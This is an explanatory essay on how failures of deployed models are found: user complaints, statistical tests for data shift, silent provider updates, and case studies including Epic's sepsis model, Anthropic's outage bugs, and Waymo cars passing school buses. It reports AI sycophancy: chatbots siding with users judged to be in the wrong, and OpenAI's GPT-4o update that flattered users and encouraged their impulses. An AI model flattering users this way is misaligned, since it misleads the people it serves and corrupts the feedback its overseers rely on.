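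Users have little reason to report a wrong answer that pleases them. Such answers can come from sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average, although forum members had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.

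The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

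They also rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that people who used the agreeable chatbot mentioned objectivity about as often as people who used the critical one, which suggests that many didn't recognise the flattery.

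The preprint had two experiments with people, and the published version added a third, with 801 participants. Some were told that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it, although AI had produced all the replies. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but agreement influenced their judgment just as much. Labeling replies as AI output therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

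However, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with a harsh one, which they told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some people may have rated the harsh chatbot lower because it scolded them, and might have liked a tactful but honest one as much as the flattering one. The study had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement.

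Nobody could check who was at fault in the 800 private quarrels either, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. This matters less for the two experiments with written scenarios, where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong and the effects were larger.

Even with these doubts, a team that chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the agreeable one. Training the next model on those ratings could make the problem worse, a risk that became widely known when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. At the message company, a customer whose reply promises a refund will probably click thumbs-up. If the bank refuses the refund two weeks later, she is more likely to complain about the bank than to change her rating.

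### People who never see the output

Some people affected by a model can't report its mistakes because they never see its output. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a team building a model to predict who might donate to a client. Someone the model overlooks never gets a request for money, so they don't know there is a mistake to report. The team discovered the gap by talking to past donors from minority backgrounds who were missing from its database, which was "full of rich white people".

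Other people see a result but can't tell it is wrong until they compare it with someone else's. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an entrepreneur who noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed their taxes jointly. If she had been the only one with a card, she would have seen a low limit and had no other to compare it with.

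Some failures don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. A healthy patient can't call her result an error, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. The fault becomes clear only when someone counts all 100 results and finds 70 healthy patients instead of about 20.

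Users may also stop using a tool without telling anyone why. Babic and colleagues suggest that doctors who find decision software unhelpful may ignore it, because they don't think of unhelpfulness as a fault to report. The manufacturer could take the lack of complaints as a sign that the software was working.

### What users find that developers miss

Despite these gaps, users find failures that developers did not anticipate. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned from users that the software was also labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when they were addressed to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. To catch this error, a tester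 would have to think of checking that combination of language, sentiment and country.

Shen and colleagues call it everyday algorithm auditing when people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it in everyday life. They explain that this can catch failures a company's own tests miss, because some failures appear only when people use a system in ways its developers didn't expect, and others are hard to recognise without the right cultural knowledge or experience. What people use a system for also changes over time.

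Users who can talk to each other can investigate a failure together instead of only complaining separately. Twitter had tested its automatic cropping software for bias before using it, but a researcher noticed that it had cut a Black colleague out of a picture and kept the researcher in. Other users then began posting their own test pictures, including some that fitted the suspected racial bias and some that didn't. People who are testing an idea also post the cases where the model does well, which provides some of the evidence that complaints usually lack.

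Most users have no such group to turn to. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who suspected that the hotel ratings were misleading had few ways to contact one another, so they mostly investigated alone. Similarly, each of the message company's customers sees only her own messages, so none of them could discover that messages in Spanish wait longer than messages in English.

The 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected can't show how often users succeed. The researchers started with well-known cases and found others by searching news and social media, so they were unlikely to find a failure that a few people noticed but nobody pursued. Some of the people in these cases also had unusual expertise. One was a professor of government and technology who found that Google's advertisements linked her name with an arrest record, then ran a formal study.

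Companies can also ask users to look for failures instead of waiting for reports. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies, all of whom had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour in AI products. Ten had also run tests within their own product teams, but said these tests missed problems because the testers knew too little about the people who would use the product. One who worked on language products said, "No one in the developing team speaks the language and knows the idioms".

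User reports can also get a problem fixed after colleagues have ignored the statistics. Five of the 12 practitioners collected users' own words partly to persuade others in their companies. One said that users' bad experiences "work way better than numbers" at getting business owners to think about a product's harms. But persuading people this way favours visible errors, since 16 annoyed customers with the wrong name make a stronger impression than two with the wrong deadline.

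The practitioners found it hard to recruit users with the relevant backgrounds to test their products, and some worried about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk. They also had to decide how much guidance to give. Users with no instructions may not know where to start, but users who are told what to look for may overlook the same failures the team does.

Combining answers can also hide a problem. Deng and colleagues warn that a majority vote can mask the bias a test is meant to find. If the message company asked 100 random customers whether it handled urgent messages well, only about two would be people who write in Spanish. If both answered no and everyone else answered yes, the company would still report 98% satisfaction.

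A better plan would be to recruit 20 customers in each language the company serves, ask them to send their usual kinds of messages, and show them how the sorter classified each message. At the sorter's usual error rate, about eight of the 20 Spanish speakers would see a mistake.

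## Can complaints reveal that the data has changed?

A panel of 20 Spanish-speaking customers can show the company how its sorter handles their messages this month, but not how it will handle them next spring, after the company has launched a new product or thieves have found a new trick. The company won't recruit a panel every week, but complaints arrive all year without anyone organising them, so they might be a team's first sign that the data has changed.

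In their 2021 study of failure reports, Cabrera and colleagues argued that reports from real users could identify failures that are missing from the test set or that arise from dataset shift. The claim is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it. The paid workers who wrote the reports were explaining a fixed set of known mistakes, so they had no shift to detect.

One practitioner in the study encountered a hand-tracking system that tended to fail when a hand was at the edge of the screen, apparently because most of the training data showed hands in the middle. A user could have described that failure in one sentence, but the mismatch with the training data had probably existed from the start, so the complaint wouldn't have shown that the data had changed. To notice a change, a developer has to compare this month's complaints with last month's, which works better for some kinds of shift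 than for others.

### What customers see when the data shifts

The first kind of change is covariate shift, which occurs here when the company opens in Mexico and gets more messages in Spanish. The sorter's daily errors rise from 17,800 to 49,000. Each affected customer still gets a slow answer, as before, but almost three times as many customers are affected. If the same share of them complains, complaints will almost triple too, but a manager could easily blame the rise on a difficult first month in a new country.

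In the label shift example, a payment outage raises the share of urgent messages from 5% to 20%. If the sorter puts one in ten urgent messages in the slow queue, it would misplace 20,000 a day instead of 5,000, and complaints would rise. But customers would also complain about the outage itself, so the company would get many more complaints even if the sorter made no mistakes.

Complaints are most useful for detecting concept shift, such as the wave of account thefts. Customers who can't log in wait just as long as they did last month, but now some of them lose money while they wait. Those customers have a much stronger reason to complain, and their complaints can reveal a change that nobody could find by studying the incoming messages.

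Complaints reveal a change only when it makes the service worse for customers, though. Suppose the team retrains the sorter to treat log-in problems as urgent, and the company then stops the thefts. The sorter will keep sending routine log-in messages to agents within minutes. Customers don't complain about fast answers, so the team won't learn from complaints that agents are wasting their time.

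### Why the stored tests keep passing

The engineer's stored tests can't detect any of these shifts. Once training ends, the numbers inside the sorter stay fixed, so the same message gets the same output every time. If 50 stored messages pass on Monday, they will pass on Friday, no matter what customers write in between.

After the account thefts begin, the expected output for the stored log-in message is still "not urgent", so that test would fail only if the engineer corrected the sorter.

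She could keep the set current by adding recent messages, but she would have to know which new kinds of message to add and what the right answers are. That leaves the team waiting again for complaints, which can take a long time to arrive.

### Twelve extra reports a day

Suppose the company launches an instalment plan, and questions about it replace 5% of the messages customers used to send. The language model that writes the replies made errors on 1% of the old messages, but it makes errors on 5% of the new ones. It still sends a million replies a day, and customers still report 0.6% of errors, the rate assumed earlier:

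| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the unchanged 95% of messages | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Errors on the other 5% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Total errors per day | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Reports per day | 60 | 72 |

The number of reports varies from day to day even when nothing has changed. If customers report errors independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Over d days the team would normally expect 60d reports, with a standard deviation of √(60d). The new messages add 12d reports. If the team sets its alarm at three standard deviations above normal, the extra reports reach that level when:

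12d = 3√(60d), so d = 9 × 60 / 12² = 3.75 days

By then the model has made 7,500 extra errors. At a company with the same percentages but only 10,000 messages a day, reports would rise from 0.6 a day to 0.72, and the same calculation gives 375 days. Its model makes 20 extra errors a day, which also adds up to 7,500 over that time.

The two totals match because the amount of traffic cancels out. If customers report a share r of errors, and errors rise by a share f, the alarm comes after 9/(r × f) extra errors. Here r is 0.006 and f is 0.2, which gives 7,500. For the same rise in errors, doubling the reporting rate would halve the number of extra errors before the alarm.

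The alarm also has only about an even chance of going off within 3.75 days. For an 80% chance, the large company would need about 6.4 days, or 12,800 extra errors. The calculation also assumes that the team starts counting on the day of the launch. If customers' messages change without any announcement, nobody knows when to start counting.

A team that knows about the launch can do much better by reading the complaints and counting those about the instalment plan. There would be about 15 a day, compared with three if the model handled the plan as well as everything else. An alarm set at ten or more of these complaints in a day would have a 93% chance of going off on the first full day, and would give a false alarm only about once in two and a half years. This method works only for subjects that someone has thought to count.

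Real complaints also violate the calculation's assumptions. The new errors may be harder to notice than the old ones. In the earlier example, 5,000 wrong deadlines a day produced only two reports. If the 2,000 extra errors were wrong deadlines, they would add 0.8 reports a day, and the alarm would take more than two years to go off.

Reports also tend to vary more than a Poisson count, because people write more on Mondays or after their bills arrive. If the daily standard deviation were 15 instead of about eight, the wait would grow from four days to 14.

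Changes in the reporting rate can mislead the team even more. A newspaper story about the company's chatbot might persuade more customers to report errors. If the rate rose from 0.6% to 0.72%, the company would get 72 reports a day from a model that hadn't become worse. Or suppose the company adds a page to its complaint form in the week of the launch, and one person in six gives up. The 12,000 errors would then produce 60 reports, as many as before.

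### Comparing this week's messages with last month's

Software can look for changes in the messages without waiting for complaints. The usual method is a two-sample test, which measures how different two sets of data are and how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The engineer could take 1,000 messages from last month and 1,000 from this week, and record the urgency score, from 0 to 1, that the sorter gives each one. Suppose 80% of the old messages score below 0.2, but only 71% of the new ones do, a gap of nine percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest such gap at any score. With 1,000 messages in each set, the largest gap would exceed about six points by chance less than 5% of the time, so a gap of nine points is good evidence of a change.

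The instalment questions would be harder to detect. They make up 5% of the traffic, so they can shift the underlying scores by at most five points, and the test needs a shift of six. With 10,000 messages in each set, it needs a shift of only about two points. The large company receives that many messages in 15 minutes and the small one in a day, so if the new questions get unusual scores, either company could detect them far sooner than by counting complaints. If they get the same scores as other messages, this test will miss them at any sample size.

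Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how well such tests work on images. They altered collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some of the images in one category. The best method compared a classifier's outputs on the old and new images, as the engineer does with urgency scores. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, it detected 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

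The tests also found real differences that did no harm. Using a collection of objects photographed from all sides, the researchers trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle and gave it views from the other half. The test detected the difference, but the classifier did just as well. Another harmless shift appeared in the standard division of the handwritten digits into training and test images, which researchers had assumed was random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

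To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues picked out the new images that looked least like the old ones and checked the classifier's answers on those. This still requires labels, but far fewer than checking every new image would.

### One set of messages, two error rates

Even a better test would need labels or assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method without labels can correctly estimate a model's accuracy under every kind of shift. This is because the new inputs can be compatible with several sets of correct answers, each of which would give the model a different accuracy.

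A cruder sorter shows why. It marks every message that mentions a card as urgent. Last month, 100 of every 1,000 messages were actually urgent. Of those, 80 mentioned a card, as did 90 of the 900 routine messages. The sorter therefore raised 90 false alarms and missed 20 urgent messages, for a total of 110 errors. This week, 310 of every 1,000 messages mention a card, up from 170, and nobody has labelled this week's messages yet.

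Perhaps customers are just writing about cards more often, and a card message is as likely to be urgent as before. That would be covariate shift. Or perhaps there are more emergencies, and people in an emergency mention their cards as often as they used to, which would be label shift. Both explanations fit the 310 messages exactly:

| Per 1,000 messages this week | Covariate shift | Label shift |
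|---|---|---|
| Messages that mention a card | 310 | 310 |
| False alarms | 164 | 70 |
| Urgent messages missed | 17 | 60 |
| Total errors | 181 | 130 |

A program that receives only the messages has to give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. According to Garg and colleagues, a team can work out the new accuracy only if its assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relationship between messages and correct answers.

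Estimates can still be useful when the assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues' own method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the message sorter was 98.2% accurate on the test set, the engineer finds the confidence level that 98.2% of test messages exceeded. If only 95% of this week's messages exceed it, she estimates that accuracy has fallen to 95%. In tests on a range of image and text collections, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

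It would probably work for new messages that make the sorter less confident. It would fail for the log-in messages, because the sorter is as confident about them as it was before the thefts, so the estimate would stay at 98.2%.

### False alarms and missed harm in hospitals

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried these tests on real changes in patient data in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and tracked a model that looked for 14 conditions. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, barely changed when the pandemic began. But a two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay.

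Judged by AUROC, the shift that set off the alarm was harmless, but AUROC may have been the wrong measure. Kore and colleagues averaged it over all the conditions. When they changed the mix of patients in a separate experiment, average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions moved more. They also warn that a model may call an X-ray normal when it shows a disease the model has never learned. A score for the original 14 conditions wouldn't count that as a mistake.

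Their test needed a lot of data. With 4,000 images it detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never did. Small clinics can take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The test was also more sensitive to some changes than to others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30% before the test detected it.

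Another Canadian study found data shifts that did coincide with worse model performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The study monitored the model's outputs for changes, without using labels. When doctors at one hospital changed how often they ordered two kinds of blood test, the monitoring detected both changes, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12.

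The same monitoring detected nothing when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test, for troponin, a sign of heart damage. That may have been the right result if the model hardly relied on troponin. The pandemic showed more clearly that comparing long periods can hide a brief shift. The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data, but when they looked at 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

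Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model whenever the monitoring detected a shift raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not retraining it. That is hard to believe, because random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The clearest evidence that alarms and harm don't always coincide comes from an October 2026 experiment in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and gave them to two public models. They compared a monitor on the models' outputs with one on their internal representations, the 1,024 numbers that each model calculates from an image before turning them into outputs. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. That gap doesn't show which monitor was right, because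 some of the alterations did make the predictions worse.

So the researchers also changed the internal numbers in a way that mathematically couldn't affect any output. The internal monitor still raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while the output monitor raised none.

The opposite error also occurred, in two other models. This time the researchers changed the internal numbers so that the outputs moved by a fixed amount. With the two larger changes, the models' probabilities became less accurate and the output monitor raised an alarm every time, but the internal monitor raised none.

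Both original models scored below the study's own minimum AUROC of 0.75, at 0.733 and 0.714. The researchers kept them and said so openly. The low scores matter little for the six false alarms, which depend on how the final layer works, not on the model's accuracy. The two further models scored above 0.75 and gave the same result.

Watching a model's outputs also has limits. The change in a model's average predicted probability was the best guide to how much less accurate its probabilities had become, but it predicted the loss of AUROC less well than assuming an average loss did.

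### When the model changes and the data doesn't

In all these examples the data changed and the model stayed the same. But many companies use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, and the provider can change it without telling them. Customers who get worse answers can't tell whether the data or the model is responsible. Stored tests can't detect changes in the data because their inputs are fixed, but for the same reason, a lasting change in their results must come from the model or the software around it.

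*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The first version of the paper included a test on 500 prime numbers. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of them as prime in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, objected in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore score 100% without knowing any mathematics. They argued that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability.

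The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. As the critics had said, the June version called almost every number composite. But the March version was doing more than guessing, at least when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Without that instruction, its accuracy was only 59.6%. The June version mostly ignored the instruction, and its answers averaged four characters, down from 638 in March. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back, so the critics' distinction between behaviour and ability still holds. Either way, a product built around the old prompt would have got worse.

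OpenAI offered both versions through its API, the connection that lets customers' programs use a model, and labelled them by date. The study therefore shows how much an update can change a model, not that OpenAI secretly altered a version it had promised to keep fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that even when the label stays the same, providers may change their software or hardware, or adjust the model to block misuse.

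That paper describes a sensitive check that tracks the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next piece of text. These probabilities can shift even when the wording of the answer doesn't, and the researchers could detect a change as small as a single step of further training. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, supplied them.

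Otherwise customers have to compare the answers themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares them with a two-sample test on a model's outputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this method on three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. On one service, answers from the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from those of the official models on both mathematics and science questions. As with tests for shifts in data, a detected difference doesn't show that the answers are worse, and passing the test doesn't prove that the model is genuine.

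*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts changes to the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) among those customers may face. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that unannounced changes also weaken published safety tests, because customers may not be using the model described in the provider's documents.

Users helped uncover a change of this kind in Claude Code in spring 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to make the tool faster. Its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

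Meanwhile, a March 26 update had introduced a bug that made the tool keep losing its earlier reasoning. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 the company added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it four days later after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in quality. Because the changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a vague decline that was hard to tell from normal variation.

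Anthropic says in *An update on Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that its API wasn't affected, so a customer who had tested the model only through the API would have found nothing wrong. Even in an affected product, a small set of tests could easily have missed the 3% drop. If the drop was from 90% of tasks passed to 87%, a customer would need about 1,800 separate tests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, by the formula used earlier.

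Not every complaint fits this explanation. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* describes an analysis of thousands of sessions by Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, who concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. The decline she described began about two months before the first of the three changes. Something else may have changed in the tool, or people may have been giving it different work. It is hard to tell which from records of ordinary use, but repeating a fixed set of tasks every week since January could have helped separate the two explanations.

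## What happened when outsiders found the failures first?

The argument over Claude Code is hard to settle partly because outsiders can't see what the developer tested or when it first suspected a problem. Developers, regulators and independent researchers have published much of that information for a few other failures, involving a hospital model, two chatbots and a fleet of driverless taxis. In some of these cases the developer's tests missed the failure, and in others somebody had already noticed it, but the developer overruled the warning or took weeks to act.

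### A sepsis model that worked in some hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and doctors have to treat it quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplies a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. The first version used a formula that combined a patient's measurements using fixed weights.

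Independent researchers could test the model because hospital records eventually show who had sepsis. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in these tests ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than random guessing) to 0.83.

Part of that range may come from differences in how researchers ran the tests. The model recalculates its score throughout a hospital stay, and many studies judge it by each patient's highest score. A patient who stays ten days has more chances of a high score than one who stays two, even if she is no sicker. Judging every score separately would give a different result. Researchers also use more than one definition of sepsis, so they can label the same patient differently, much as support agents can disagree about what is urgent.

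A hospital where the model did badly could have found this out from its own past records. But health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, as *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* points out. An average result from other hospitals couldn't have shown them where their own result fell in the range.

Epic released a second version in November 2022 that learns from each hospital's data and combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula. The same multicenter study followed this version through 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results look much better, but the study also found large differences between institutions, a heavy burden of alerts, and a low share of correct alerts.

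A model can have a good AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms, because most patients never develop sepsis. If 50 of every 1,000 patients do, and the model raises an alert for 80% of them and 20% of the others, it produces 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so about five of every six are wrong. Such a model could easily have an AUROC in the range the study found.

The study recommends that hospitals test the new version locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. Local testing is still necessary because each hospital now trains its own copy, so a good result for one copy is weak evidence about another.

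### Answers that got worse on some servers

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

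The investigation uncovered three bugs, all in the systems that run the models:

- **Wrong servers:** from August 5, some requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts.
- **Stray characters:** from August 25, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
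- **Lost words:** a change in late August exposed a fault in other software that could make the model ignore the most likely next word.

The third bug dated back to December 2024, when engineers noticed the most likely word occasionally disappearing and added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a deeper fault. The engineer in the Berkeley interviews who didn't dare remove old rules from a model was worried about this risk.

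Anthropic had taken many of the precautions that the Berkeley engineers described. It ran benchmarks and safety tests, its engineers tried the models by hand, and it released changes to small groups first. But these tests missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

At first, the server bug also affected too few requests for most test sets to detect it. If a model normally passed 90% of its tests and the 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers all failed, its pass rate would fall to 89.3%. The company would need about 28,000 separate tests on each version for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, according to the formula used earlier to compare two versions. The real drop was probably smaller, since a worse answer can still be correct.

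On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. If all of those requests had failed, about 100 tests on each version would have been enough to detect the bug. But the tests would have had to run at that time, on the servers customers were using. Anthropic later promised to run its quality tests continuously on those servers.

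About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. But the errors clustered because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some people got one bad answer after another while most got none, so their complaints seemed to contradict each other.

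Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Its privacy rules, which protect customers, also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't sent in as feedback, so reports without examples were harder to investigate.

The company undid the change behind the stray characters on September 2 and began correcting the server bug on September 4. It undid the third change for one model on September 4, and for Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing complaints that fitted the same fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marked it resolved on September 17, but according to the postmortem, the server fix did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon until September 18.

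Besides the continuous tests, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and a check for unexpected characters before each release. Six months later, in the Claude Code case of spring 2026, users again noticed a decline before the company had identified its causes. This doesn't show that the promised tests failed, because the 2025 bugs were in the servers, while the 2026 changes were in the product built around the model. Tests designed to catch a broken server could have passed throughout.

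The two cases also differ in that the company had knowingly traded a little quality for speed in 2026. Users' complaints showed that they valued the trade differently.

### When the testers had doubts and the users didn't

OpenAI had more warning about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the results of each kind of pre-release test.

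Results from the stored tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although the company's researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might cause and with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.

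OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, and the new version did well. The company measured this by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct choices between answers, and how people used the product.

The third source was a group of in-house experts who try each new model by hand before release, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style.

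OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the update, which had done well in tests and with users but left some of its experts uneasy. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". The hand testing had given a better sign than the formal tests that something needed investigation.

The user test was also not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the new model, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge whether the model was better. Users' liking for flattery could therefore influence both. The company thinks training on these ratings weakened another training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

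OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes led to the excessive flattery, though it presents this as an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its final tests covered the combined model, so testing the changes separately doesn't fully explain why the company missed the problem.

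We can easily give the expert testers too much credit in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about an update that turned out fine. If they doubted most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence, but if they rarely had doubts, OpenAI should have delayed the release. A record of testers' doubts and how each update turned out would show which was true.

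OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company admitted putting too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

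Nobody knows how many people received a harmful answer in those few days. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which is only an upper limit on the number exposed. Many of them would have used another model or asked about something where flattery hardly mattered.

The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good and the evidence is hard to quantify. In some cases, it will let interested users try a model early and comment on it.

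### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo.

A news report about the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists that one report and no complaints from the public. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

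The Atlanta incident also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. By November 20 the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes these violations.

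Waymo says its own monitoring found the problem first. In its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company says this monitoring identified a car that slowed for a school bus on September 22 and then continued too soon. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events.

Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, it changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Each part of the software could seem reasonable on its own, but together they made the car break the law. The report doesn't list the tests Waymo had run on the August release, so readers can't tell from it whether any included a stopped school bus.

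The faulty software may not explain every violation. It dated from August 20 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district counted violations from the first week of classes in August, and that Atlanta's schools counted nine after May 2025. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. The other violations may have had different causes, and the bus cameras had probably recorded some of them before Waymo's monitoring caught its first case.

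### Did Waymo's first fix hold?

Waymo decided on October 30 to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It tested the new software and installed it on the fleet in stages between November 5 and November 17. The Austin district complained that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school.

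Those five violations were weaker evidence than the district thought, because some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 violations happened on November 14, three days before the installation finished, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo may have given the district the wrong impression by suggesting in its letter that the work was complete when it had only begun.

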